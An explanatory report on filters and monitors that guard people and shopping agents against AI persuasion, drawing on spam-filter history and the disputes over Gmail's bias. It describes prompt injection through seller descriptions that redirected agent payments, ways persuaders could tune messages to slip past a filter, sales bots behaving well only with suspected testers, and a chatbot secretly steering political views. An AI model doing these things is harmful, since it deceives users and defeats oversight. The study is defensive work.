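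Scarcity claims, a standard way to rush human shoppers, had almost no value here. AI persuaders also seem to use them less on other AI systems. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), agents that tried to persuade another agent appealed to authority in 87% of conversations and to scarcity in 11%. A filter trained on tactics aimed at people may therefore check for the wrong tactics when it protects an assistant.

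A store can also influence an assistant through its page layout. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three models choose among eight products in two rows, and randomly varied the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

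A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being bought from 10% to about 8% or 9%, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the store raised it to between 20% and 43%. The researchers also had another model reword one product's description without inventing any features. Three quarters of these attempts made no significant difference, but the best one raised the product's share of purchases by 23.6 percentage points.

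When sellers have agents too, speed can matter more than quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' assistants ordered from restaurants' and contractors' agents. Depending on the model, the assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and they hardly ever accepted the third. A sales bot could exploit this by answering quickly.

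### Dark patterns and steering by the store

Assistants that click through websites also encounter dark patterns. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, tested six such agents on imitation websites that used tricks such as adding an unrequested warranty to the basket. When one dark pattern was present, the agents fell for it 41% of the time on average.

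The agents that were best at completing tasks were also the easiest to trick. Two of the strongest fell for about 70% of the dark patterns, apparently because they clicked through whatever stood in their way. Weaker agents often avoided the tricks only because they got stuck before reaching them. In a small follow-up test, the researchers told the agents exactly which trick to expect and how to avoid it, but the agents still fell for it 43% of the time. Written advice thus helped these agents less than it helped COAX-BENCH's simulated users.

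The newest results come from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), which tested shopping agents on nine imitation marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product best met the user's request. Agents did each task twice, once on a neutral site and once on a site that steered shoppers towards other products with sponsored placement, biased ranking, fees revealed late in the purchase and five other common methods. The site never misstated a fact, and the agent could find all the information it needed before buying. The table shows how often agents bought the best product.

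| Agent and task | Neutral site | Steering site |
|---|---|---|
| Five model families, 52 tasks | 78.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort, same tasks | 91.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort, 2,112 products per task | 90.0% | 0% |

Stronger models and those that reasoned for longer did better. On 20 tasks in the general store, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product on the steering site 52% of the time with low reasoning effort and 90% with high effort. But in the catalogue of 2,112 products, all 50 attempts failed even with high effort. Each time, the agent bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results.

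Placement affected how agents judged products as well as which ones they saw. In one test, agents opened an inferior product's page in 45 of 60 attempts but never bought it. After the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents bought it in 48 of 60. The benefit of the higher position evidently outweighed the small penalty for the word "Sponsored".

A filter that reads messages for manipulation would miss most of this steering, because the facts are true and much of the influence comes from their order. To catch it, the filter would have to examine how the assistant searched. Li and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so their results don't show that shoppers would do better alone, and few people would read 88 pages of results either.

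### An assistant that sets the priorities

Some failures came from how agents interpreted the user's request, not from the store. Li and colleagues asked agents for products that were best on two qualities, without saying which mattered more, and varied only the order in which the request named the qualities. The agents bought the inspected product that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 attempts with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Some agents explained that the user wanted to prioritise that quality, although the request had not ranked the two.

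This is a serious problem for a filter meant to protect people without choosing for them. A shopper who asks for a "quiet, cheap" machine may get a different one from a shopper who asks for a "cheap, quiet" machine. Because the assistant reports only the outcome, neither shopper learns that it weighed price against noise for them. An assistant can avoid this by showing two or three options when the request doesn't say which matters more.

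The researchers had the model write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool for checking whether it had searched enough and whether any missing fact could change the choice. Together, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the large catalogue from 0% to 80%. Putting similar advice in the instructions raised it to only 13%. The checking tool accounted for most of the gain, since the model reached 67% with the tool but without the written requirements.

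Giving the checking to a separate model may also help. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an agent that looked for dark patterns in data brokers' privacy request forms. The best version recognised several kinds of obstruction well, although security checks and unfinished forms often stopped it. Models can apparently identify some dark patterns when that is their only task, even though shopping agents fall for them. A live monitor could therefore watch the assistant as it would watch a chat on a person's behalf.

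The procedure works less well for an assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, found the best product in only 4% of the general-store tasks even with the procedure. Training on examples from a stronger model raised this to 23%. For now, a shopper who wants an assistant that resists steering probably has to send the details of the purchase to a company's server.

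An assistant that replies for the user can also give information away. If it tells a sales bot that the budget is £700, the bot has little reason to offer a machine for £430. Even without a stated budget, the assistant's questions may reveal how much the user can pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a test for this in which a separate model estimates the most the buyer would pay from the transcript alone. The makers of an assistant could run this test on its conversations before letting it negotiate.

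### Hidden instructions and permissions

An assistant that reads other people's messages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a sender includes commands for the assistant, sometimes where a human reader wouldn't see them. This can work because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the sender's message as text, and it can treat part of the message as an instruction.

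Bansal and colleagues put such commands into the business descriptions in their simulated market. The commands often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the assistant ran on GPT-4o or the open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. They had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the Qwen3-4B result suggests that filters running on phones could be vulnerable. Qwen3-4B is about the same size as the small monitor that did well in the COAX-BENCH simulations, where the persuaders tried to influence the user and not the monitor.

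Every kind of filter is vulnerable to hidden instructions, since it has to read messages from strangers to judge them. The damage these instructions can do depends on what the filter has permission to do.

| Permission | What a misled filter could do |
|---|---|
| Show notes | Stay silent or call a dishonest offer safe |
| Rewrite messages | Repeat the persuader's claims in its own words |
| Hide messages | Hide a competitor's better offer |
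| Reply | Reveal the user's budget or address |
| Pay | Send money to the wrong seller |

A filter should therefore have only the permissions it needs. A live monitor doesn't need access to a payment card or the ability to send messages. In a shopping assistant, the model that reads the seller's messages can be separate from the software that makes payments. The model would pass on only a few fixed details, such as the product's model number, price and delivery date, so the payment software would never process the seller's text. A dishonest seller could still get a false price through, but could not send the payment software a command to empty the account.

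The payment software can also enforce a spending limit that no message can change, and ask the user to approve each purchase. Approving purchases takes up some of the time that delegation saves. It protects the user only if the request gives enough information to judge the purchase, including the full price, the seller's name and how many products the assistant compared. A shopper who learns that the assistant looked at 24 of 2,112 machines can tell it to keep looking.

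## How persuaders adapt: what spam filtering shows

If a filter reduces a store's sales, the store can change how its bot writes. The trials of live monitors didn't test this, because no persuader in them practised against the monitor. Email spam offers a much longer record. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) dates the first papers on statistical spam filters to 1998, and spammers and filter makers have been reacting to each other ever since.

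### From word counts to shared reports

Programmers wrote the rules of early spam filters by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of a collection of spam and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

Graham then had a program work out the rules. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and turned the counts into a spam probability for each word. A word that appeared only in spam got 0.99, and one that appeared only in legitimate mail got 0.01. For each new message, the program took the 15 words with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them using a form of Bayes' rule:

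spam probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

One message contained "madam", "promotion" and "republic", each with a spam probability of 0.99, and four other suspicious words, including "investment" (0.86). It also contained eight innocent words, including "shortest" (0.05) and "sorry" (0.08). If p is a word's spam probability, the product of the 15 values of p is about 9.3 times the product of the 15 values of 1 − p. The message's spam probability is therefore 9.3 ÷ 10.3, just over Graham's cut-off of 0.9, so the filter caught it. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate messages.

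Spammers responded by padding their messages with innocent words, which lower the spam probability that the formula produces. "Perl", the name of a programming language, scored 0.01 in Graham's mail, and adding that one word would have cut the message's spam probability from 90% to 2%. But few spammers would guess that "perl" would help them reach Graham, and it wouldn't help them reach most other people. Graham therefore wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail, so that a message tuned to pass one filter might be caught by another.

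Filter makers also began to judge the sender, sharing blacklists of computers that sent spam. *Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, describes how these blacklists pushed spammers towards botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and ordinary webmail accounts.

Large mail providers can also pool signals from all their users. When some people report a message as spam, the provider can block it for everyone. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) reports that a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware helped Gmail block 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

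Spammers haven't given up. The security company Kaspersky (2026) classified 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam, but most people see little of it. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* states that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* puts the number of Gmail users at 2.5 billion, which works out to about six blocked emails per user per day. The 99.9% is Google's own figure, and no provider can count spam that neither its software nor its users recognise.

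### A game between the spammer and the filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that would get a message past the filter, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. The cost can include lost sales, so spammers won't alter an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product.

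The researchers simulated this with 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Each delivered spam message earned the spammer 20 units, and each word added or replaced subtracted one unit, so the spammer would change at most about 20 words per message. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary word-probability filter | Filter that expects disguises |
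|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | Not applicable |
| Adding innocent words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Padding made the ordinary filter useless. For each incoming message, the second filter works out which spam messages a spammer could have disguised to produce it, and counts them as evidence of spam. This cancelled the effect of padding without blocking any legitimate mail, though it was less effective against synonyms.

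However, the simulated spammer adapted only to the ordinary filter, so the second filter was always one move ahead. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other in a version of the padding game, and the game never settled. The spammer added innocent words until the filter treated them as suspicious, then dropped them until the filter treated them as innocent again.

Both sides also began with complete information about each other. Lowd and Meek considered this unrealistic. In *Adversarial Learning*, they studied how a spammer could learn enough about an unknown filter to get past it. They found efficient ways to do this for filters that add up a weight for each word, and demonstrated them on real spam data. Keeping a filter's rules secret may therefore only slow an opponent down.

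### Why raising the spammer's costs worked

A spam filter can let some messages through and still hurt the spammer's business. *Combating Spam* (Schneier, 2005) points out that filtering out 99% of spam makes each delivered message 100 times more expensive, because the spammer has to send 100 for each one that arrives. Graham estimated that spam got at most 15 responses per million messages, compared with 3,000 for a mailed catalogue, and said it was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing.

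Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam brings in so little revenue per message that spammers can't absorb much extra cost.

Filters also weaken the messages that get through. Graham predicted that the spam of the future would be a short, bland greeting followed by a link, because filters would block anything with much more of a sales pitch. Such a message would draw fewer responses. This loss is an evasion cost, the persuasive effect a persuader gives up by changing its messages to avoid detection.

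Spammers faced other pressures besides filtering. Levchenko and colleagues followed nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam in late 2010 and made more than 100 purchases to find out how spammers got paid. A spammer could replace a blocked web address for less than a dollar. But just three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised by spam in the study, and finding a new bank could take days or weeks.

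Brand owners and card companies then went after those bank accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) compared 48 merchant accounts that went out of use after a complaint with 185 that did so without one. Sellers moved to a different bank in 69% of the cases with a complaint and 46% of those without. A forced move could cost a seller more than $1 million that the old bank held back. Most sellers of counterfeit software shut down, at least for a time, because brand owners pursued every new account the sellers opened.

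The sellers who stayed in business lost sales by trying to avoid complaints. Some online pharmacies began to demand photo identification, which made undercover purchases harder but also drove away real customers. A marketer for one such pharmacy reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others replaced brand names like Viagra with the generic name, sildenafil citrate, which many customers wouldn't recognise. These accounts show that real businesses gave up sales to avoid detection, but they are weak evidence of the exact losses because they come from sellers' forums and the researchers' own observations.

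### How persuasion differs from spam

A store using a sales bot can afford to spend much more per sale than a spammer can. Suppose each chat costs the store 10 pence and one in 20 sells a washing machine, so the store spends £2 on chats per sale. If a filter cut the success rate to one in 200, the store would spend £20 per sale, which it might still accept on a £640 machine. The extra chats would cost too little to matter, so the filter would have to hurt the store by reducing its sales.

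Pooling signals across users is also harder. Spammers often send much the same text to millions of people, so filters can use early reports to protect later recipients. An AI persuader can write each message for one person, which leaves little repeated text to match. A filter that runs privately on each user's device sends no reports unless its user agrees. Users can also report only what they notice, and in the AI Watchdog trial they noticed very little.

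A persuader can install its own copy of a public filter and test messages against it. The filter's maker could keep the model on a server and limit how many messages each account may check, but users would then have to send their conversations to that server. Graham's idea of personal filters could also help. If each user's filter has learned from different conversations, a persuader can't be sure that a message that passes its own copy will pass the user's. However, these differences would also make it harder for the maker to find and fix mistakes.

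Some differences from spam favour the filter. A spammer can abandon a web address after a day, but an established store wants to keep its name. A filter company could send test shoppers to the store's bot, record any false deadlines the bot gives them, and warn all the filter's users without reading their chats. The store might respond by trying to identify the testers. The online pharmacies that McCoy and colleagues studied did this by phoning new customers and refusing cards from certain banks. A sales bot could evade testing more easily, by behaving well with any shopper it suspects of being a tester.

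### What it costs to get past a filter

A persuader that faces a filter has to balance how persuasive a message is against how likely it is to pass. If a caught message has no effect, the persuader does best with the style that gives the highest value of:

expected effect = chance of passing × effect if passed

In the sponsored-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the openly persuading chatbot raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points compared with the search page, and the chatbot that hid its intent raised it by 18.3. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the open persuasion and 30% of the concealed kind. These catch rates are invented, because the experiment had no filter.

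| Style | Effect if passed | Chance of passing | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 38.8 points | 20% | 7.8 points |
| Concealed | 18.3 points | 70% | 12.8 points |

The persuader chooses concealment and keeps 12.8 points, a third of the original effect. Of the 26 points it loses, 20.5 come from switching to a weaker style and only 5.5 from messages the filter catches. A test of this filter in everyday use would show a recall of only 30%, even though the filter prevents two thirds of the effect. Recall alone can therefore badly understate how much persuasion a filter prevents once persuaders have adapted to it.

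The filter would be useful even if it caught no concealed persuasion. Concealed persuasion would then have its full effect of 18.3 points, and the persuader would prefer it as long as the filter caught more than about 53% of open persuasion, but the effect would still fall by more than half.

The calculation is less favourable for a filter that only warns. If a warning halves a message's effect instead of removing it, and catch rates stay the same, open persuasion would be worth 23.3 points and concealed persuasion 15.6. The persuader would then have no reason to conceal its persuasion, and would keep 60% of its original effect. A live monitor needs warnings that people act on, because weak warnings protect users less and give persuaders less reason to tone down their messages. However, the formula leaves out the later sales a store may lose if a warned shopper leaves and doesn't come back.

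A persuader can easily evade a filter that relies on features that play no part in persuading people. Image-based ad blockers are an extreme case. They examine what a page looks like, so that websites can't defeat them by rewriting the page's code. In 2019 Tramèr and colleagues showed that slight changes to images could mislead all seven detectors they tested. People could hardly see the changes, so an altered advert would sell as well as the original. The researchers also made a blocker remove another user's harmless post.

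A persuader has less room for invisible changes in text, because a filter processes mostly the same words that the user reads. But a bot can still easily swap one phrase for another. The random forest in the tests of advertising styles missed more than half of the adverts once their wording changed, and nothing suggests that the new wording was much worse at selling. Rewording works less well against a filter that checks whether a deadline is real. To get past that filter, a store has to drop the deadline, make it genuine or find some other form of pressure.

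Some of these changes would be a success for the filter. If the bot's best way to avoid a warning is to give true and relevant reasons, the shopper gets honest advice. But the bot can also avoid warnings by leaving out bad news, which is much harder to detect, so a drop in warnings could mean either.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The best evidence on how much concealment weakens persuasion in ordinary use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

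One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could mention the subject at most once in a relevant conversation. If a second model judged that a reply's closing paragraph had forced the subject in, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's position.

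| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income | 54 per conversation | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

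The effect of hidden persuasion plausibly lies between practically zero and 0.069 standard deviations, so it is very likely small.

One reason was a lack of opportunity. Participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, but after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of the hidden-persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

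But the messages also had little effect on the people who received them. After adjusting for those who received none, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages, but their opinions shifted no more than other people's. A sentence or two about basic income during a conversation about household budgeting is evidently less persuasive than a full argument.

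Differences in timing somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but many people had read the hidden messages days or weeks before the final survey. Among participants who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison wasn't part of the original plan, and these participants may have differed from the rest.

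The concealment was also imperfect. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to feel the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they didn't use it less during the study. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, which would make the persuasion easier to notice.

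These results are reassuring about a general-purpose chatbot with a hidden political aim, but much less so about a store's bot. Shoppers open a chat with a store to talk about what it sells, so the bot can start persuading them immediately. A smaller experiment in the same study was closer to this situation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and instructed it to give some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Hidden steering thus had about five times the effect of the main campaign when the subject was certain to come up.

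The researchers also deliberately kept the instructions restrained and didn't train the models to persuade, which a determined company might do. However, opinions on basic income should have been easy to change, because few Americans have firm views on it. Attitudes towards abortion or a well-known candidate would probably change less.

The researchers suggest that outsiders could detect such a campaign by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. Detection would be harder with a filter on one person's device, because the subject might come up only two or three times in eight weeks.

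### Hiding from people and hiding from software

Both experiments suggest that concealing persuasion makes it less effective. Concealment reduced the book-selling chatbot's effect by about half and the political chatbot's by most, although much of the second reduction came from a lack of opportunities to persuade. But both chatbots were concealing their persuasion from people rather than from a trained filter, which would detect different things.

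A persuader could lose more sales by hiding from a filter than by hiding from human readers. Even when the book-selling chatbot concealed its intent, it wrote more words about sponsored books than about others. Few readers would count the words, but software can do so instantly. To remove that clue, the chatbot would have to describe all the books at similar length, and might then sell fewer sponsored ones.

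Evading the filter could also weaken persuasion much less. A persuader that only has to fool software doesn't need to be subtle with the user. If it finds a form of flattery that the filter doesn't detect, it can use that flattery freely. The chatbots in both experiments also followed written instructions, without any feedback on what led to their detection. A company that tests thousands of messages against a filter might find a style that keeps 30 of the original 38.8 points and that the filter still catches only 30% of the time. The persuader would then keep 21 points, more than half of its original effect instead of a third.

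The same uncertainty applies to the encouraging finding that weak monitors did almost as well as strong ones in simulations. A small filter that anyone can download may be good for privacy, but it may also be the easiest kind for persuaders to test their messages against.

An experiment could measure how much persuasiveness messages lose when they are revised to evade a filter. Researchers would give a persuader a working filter and let it revise its messages until most of them pass, then test the revised messages on people who have the filter and people who don't. They would then retrain the filter on the messages it missed and repeat the process. The filter is working if the messages that pass become less persuasive with each round, even if its recall stays low. If they stay as persuasive as the originals, the persuader has found a way round it. With about 400 people per group, as in the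 book experiment, three rounds and a control group would need about 2,800 people and could detect differences of about 10 percentage points.

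## False alarms and uneven treatment

Making a filter more sensitive can catch more of the persuaders that adapt, but it will also raise more false alarms. These make users miss good advice and honest senders lose an audience, and some senders may be wrongly flagged more often than others. Gmail's handling of American campaign emails has led to years of argument over such uneven treatment.

### How many alarms would be right

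The AI Watchdog trial provides error rates for a live monitor in use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed each participant 28 chatbot messages, 10 with a scripted dark pattern and 18 without. In the group with dismissable warnings, the classifier missed an average of 1.27 of the 10 and raised 4.07 alarms on the other 18. That gives:

- recall: (10 − 1.27) ÷ 10 = 87%
- false-alarm rate: 4.07 ÷ 18 = 23%
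- precision: 8.73 ÷ (8.73 + 4.07) = 68%

The precision looks tolerable only because 36% of the messages were manipulative by design. If the true share were 1%, 10 of every 1,000 messages would be manipulative, and the filter would catch about 8.7 of them. It would also raise about 224 false alarms on the 990 harmless messages, so fewer than 4% of its roughly 233 alarms would be correct.

For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could raise only as many false alarms as correct ones, or 8.7 per 990 harmless messages. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.88%, about 26 times lower than in the trial. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

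| Share of messages that are manipulative | Correct alarms at the trial's error rates | False-alarm rate needed for half to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (the trial) | 68% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 30% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 17% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 0.88% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.09% |

The script is an imperfect standard, since the two researchers who checked a sample each found a dark pattern in only 88% of the messages scripted to contain one and in 2% of the others. But even if the classifier was right in every doubtful case, its false-alarm rate would still be about 20%. At that rate, if 1% of messages contained a dark pattern, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

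A filter can improve these odds by running only where manipulation is common, such as in chats with sales bots. But it still has to check many messages per chat. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.88% per message, a harmless 20-message chat would have a 16% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

### What a false alarm costs

The most direct harm from false alarms is that people turn down good advice, as some participants in *LLM Wardens* did when the monitor cast doubt on an honest broker.

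False alarms also make people more likely to ignore later warnings. Better timing may help a little. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people were much less likely to disregard a security warning if it appeared when they weren't busy with something else. A live monitor could delay its warning until the user stops typing, but this wouldn't make the warning more accurate.

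False alarms also harm honest senders. Suppose a store's bot truthfully mentions that a sale ends on Sunday, and a popular filter flags every deadline it can't confirm. The store loses customers and may never learn why, because the warning appears only on the shopper's screen. The shopper is unlikely to complain either, since someone who leaves the chat seldom finds out that the deadline was real.

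### Setting the threshold

Many classifiers can estimate the probability that a message is manipulative, and the filter's maker chooses how high it must be to trigger a warning. Let p be that probability, L the average loss a warning prevents when the message is manipulative, and C the average harm it does when the message is harmless. A warning is worth giving if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

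p > C ÷ (C + L)

The amounts in this table are invented.

| Purchase | Harm from a false alarm (C) | Loss a correct warning prevents (L) | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone case | £0.50 | £1 | 33% |
| Washing machine | £2 | £38 | 5% |
| Loan | £5 | £995 | 0.5% |

When the stakes are higher, a false alarm can also do more harm, so a lower threshold isn't always justified. If a health chatbot correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, a note questioning its use of urgency could do far more harm than missing a sales trick. The threshold should also depend on what the filter does. Blocking a harmless message usually harms the user more than putting a note beside it, so a filter might warn at 5% and block only above 95%.

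The formula works only if the probabilities are realistic, and training can distort them. Suppose half the messages in a classifier's training data were manipulative, and the classifier gives a new message a 90% probability of being manipulative, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the user's messages are manipulative, correcting for the difference means multiplying the odds by 1/99, which lowers the probability to about 8%. That would justify a warning about the washing machine but not about the phone case.

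The best classifier also depends on how common manipulation is. In the 90-message test that Poonsiriwong and colleagues used to choose a classifier, the winner missed 2 of 30 dark patterns and raised 5 false alarms. The runner-up missed none and raised 11. With that mix of messages, the runner-up is better if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 1% of messages contained dark patterns, a miss would have to do about 150 times as much harm for the runner-up to be better. The test was too small for these figures to be precise, but they show why a filter's maker shouldn't choose a classifier by its score on a collection where manipulation is much more common than in real use.

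### How Gmail treated campaign emails

Spam filters make the same trade-off, and Republicans have long complained that Gmail's mistakes mostly hurt them. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo during the 2020 election. They opened 34 accounts on each service, subscribed all of them to emails from Joe Biden, Donald Trump and 234 candidates for Congress, and collected 318,108 emails in five months.

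On each service, they left 22 accounts untouched to measure the filter's normal behaviour and used the other 12 to test how it responds to its user. In four of the 12 they read every email, in four they moved all inbox mail to the spam folder, and in four they moved all spam to the inbox.

| Accounts | Democratic emails sent to spam | Republican emails sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
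| Gmail, after moving inbox emails to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| Gmail, after moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% |
| Outlook, untouched | 95.8% | 75.4% |

Yahoo leaned the same way as Outlook, with a gap of 14.2 percentage points. Reading the emails made almost no difference on any service. Gmail responded strongly when users moved emails out of spam, while Outlook and Yahoo hardly responded. The age, ethnicity and gender that the researchers gave the account holders had no effect.

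The Gmail result is often misquoted. WinRed, the main platform for online donations to Republicans, says in *GOP Unity Forces Google to Back Down* that Gmail marked 59% more Republican emails as spam. The gap was 59 percentage points, so a Republican email was about eight times as likely to go to spam as a Democratic one. WinRed also says Gmail kept filtering candidates' emails after staff repeatedly moved them to the inbox, which doesn't fit the 5.3% in the study.

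Part of the gap could have come from differences in how the parties write. Iqbal and colleagues therefore compared Republican emails with similar Democratic ones, matching them on features such as length, links and capital letters, and separately on topic. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, so writing style probably doesn't explain most of it. But the researchers could match only the contents of the emails and had no data on how many other users had reported each sender.

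### The complaints and the lawsuit

Republican committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in April 2022, arguing that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats. According to the FEC's *MUR 7991* (2023), Google replied that its filter considers the sender's domain, whether the sender has proved its identity, and what users report as spam. Google also objected that the study used only 34 Gmail accounts, with four for each kind of user action.

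The commission voted 6 to 0 in January 2023 to dismiss the complaint. It found that Google ran the filter for commercial reasons. According to Techdirt's *As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP’s Whiny Complaint*, the commission reasoned that this was enough to dismiss the complaint even if the study had proved an unequal effect.

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. According to Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, the RNC's evidence of intent was that this stopped once it sued, even though it was then sending more emails. The trial judge called the claim of bad faith "pure speculation" and dismissed the case.

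The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* in January 2026 without deciding whether the filter was biased. The judges reasoned that filtering is a service Google provides to Gmail's users, and the RNC was not one of them. They also worried that a legal duty towards senders could discourage useful spam filtering. The decision sets no precedent, but similar reasoning would help a user-side filter, which also works for the recipient, and would leave an honest sender with little legal remedy for false alarms.

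The complaints returned in 2025, when the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory reported that Gmail was labelling emails with WinRed links as dangerous. According to Townhall, a conservative news site, the firm had tested emails that were identical except for the donation link, and those with links to the Democratic platform ActBlue got through.

In a letter that August, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering could break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. He relied on press reports and complaints to the FTC, and argued that the known political preferences of Google's employees made the reports more credible. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) notes that the letter did not announce an investigation and that Google denied any political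 bias.

### Unequal rates and intent

The 2020 study is good evidence that Gmail treated the two parties' emails very differently, but poor evidence that anyone at Google wanted this. The study also found that Microsoft's and Yahoo's filters favored Republicans, so if unequal rates proved intent, those companies must have been helping Republicans on purpose. Iqbal and colleagues write that they have "no reason to believe" the services did it deliberately, and suggest that a filter could have learned the difference from voters who marked some campaigns' emails as spam.

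The senders' behaviour is another possible explanation. The security journalist Krebs (2025) reports data from companies that run spam traps, which are email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything. A campaign that sends mail to one has probably bought addresses or collected them from websites. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed emails reached one company's traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails. SURBL, which publishes a blocklist of suspicious web addresses, found a similar pattern.

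This could also explain Targeted Victory's test. Swapping the link in an otherwise identical email shows that the filter treats the two links differently, but the cause could be political bias or the links' records with spam traps. Either way, users who signed up for the emails lose them. The filter also catches emails from a Republican campaign that has never bought an address, because it uses the same WinRed link as campaigns that have bought them.

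The losses may have been large. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) describes a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods in 2025. From 30 June to 15 September, first-time WinRed donations from people with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo addresses were 75% below normal. This period ended when Google stopped using an outside blocklist. Earlier, from February to April, donations from Outlook users alone had fallen 83%.

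Ellis and Powell estimate a total of 142,126 missing donations worth $117 million, or about $820 each. That average seems high for a first gift prompted by an email, so the dollar figure is less convincing than the fall in donations. Donations fell on three competing services, which suggests a shared cause, such as a blocklist, and makes a decision by Google alone less likely.

The gap may have outlasted the blocklist. Townhall reports that Inbox.GOP, a partisan group, reviewed more than 12,000 emails in early 2026 and found that 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican ones reached the inbox. This difference, too, could come from bias, different sending habits, or both.

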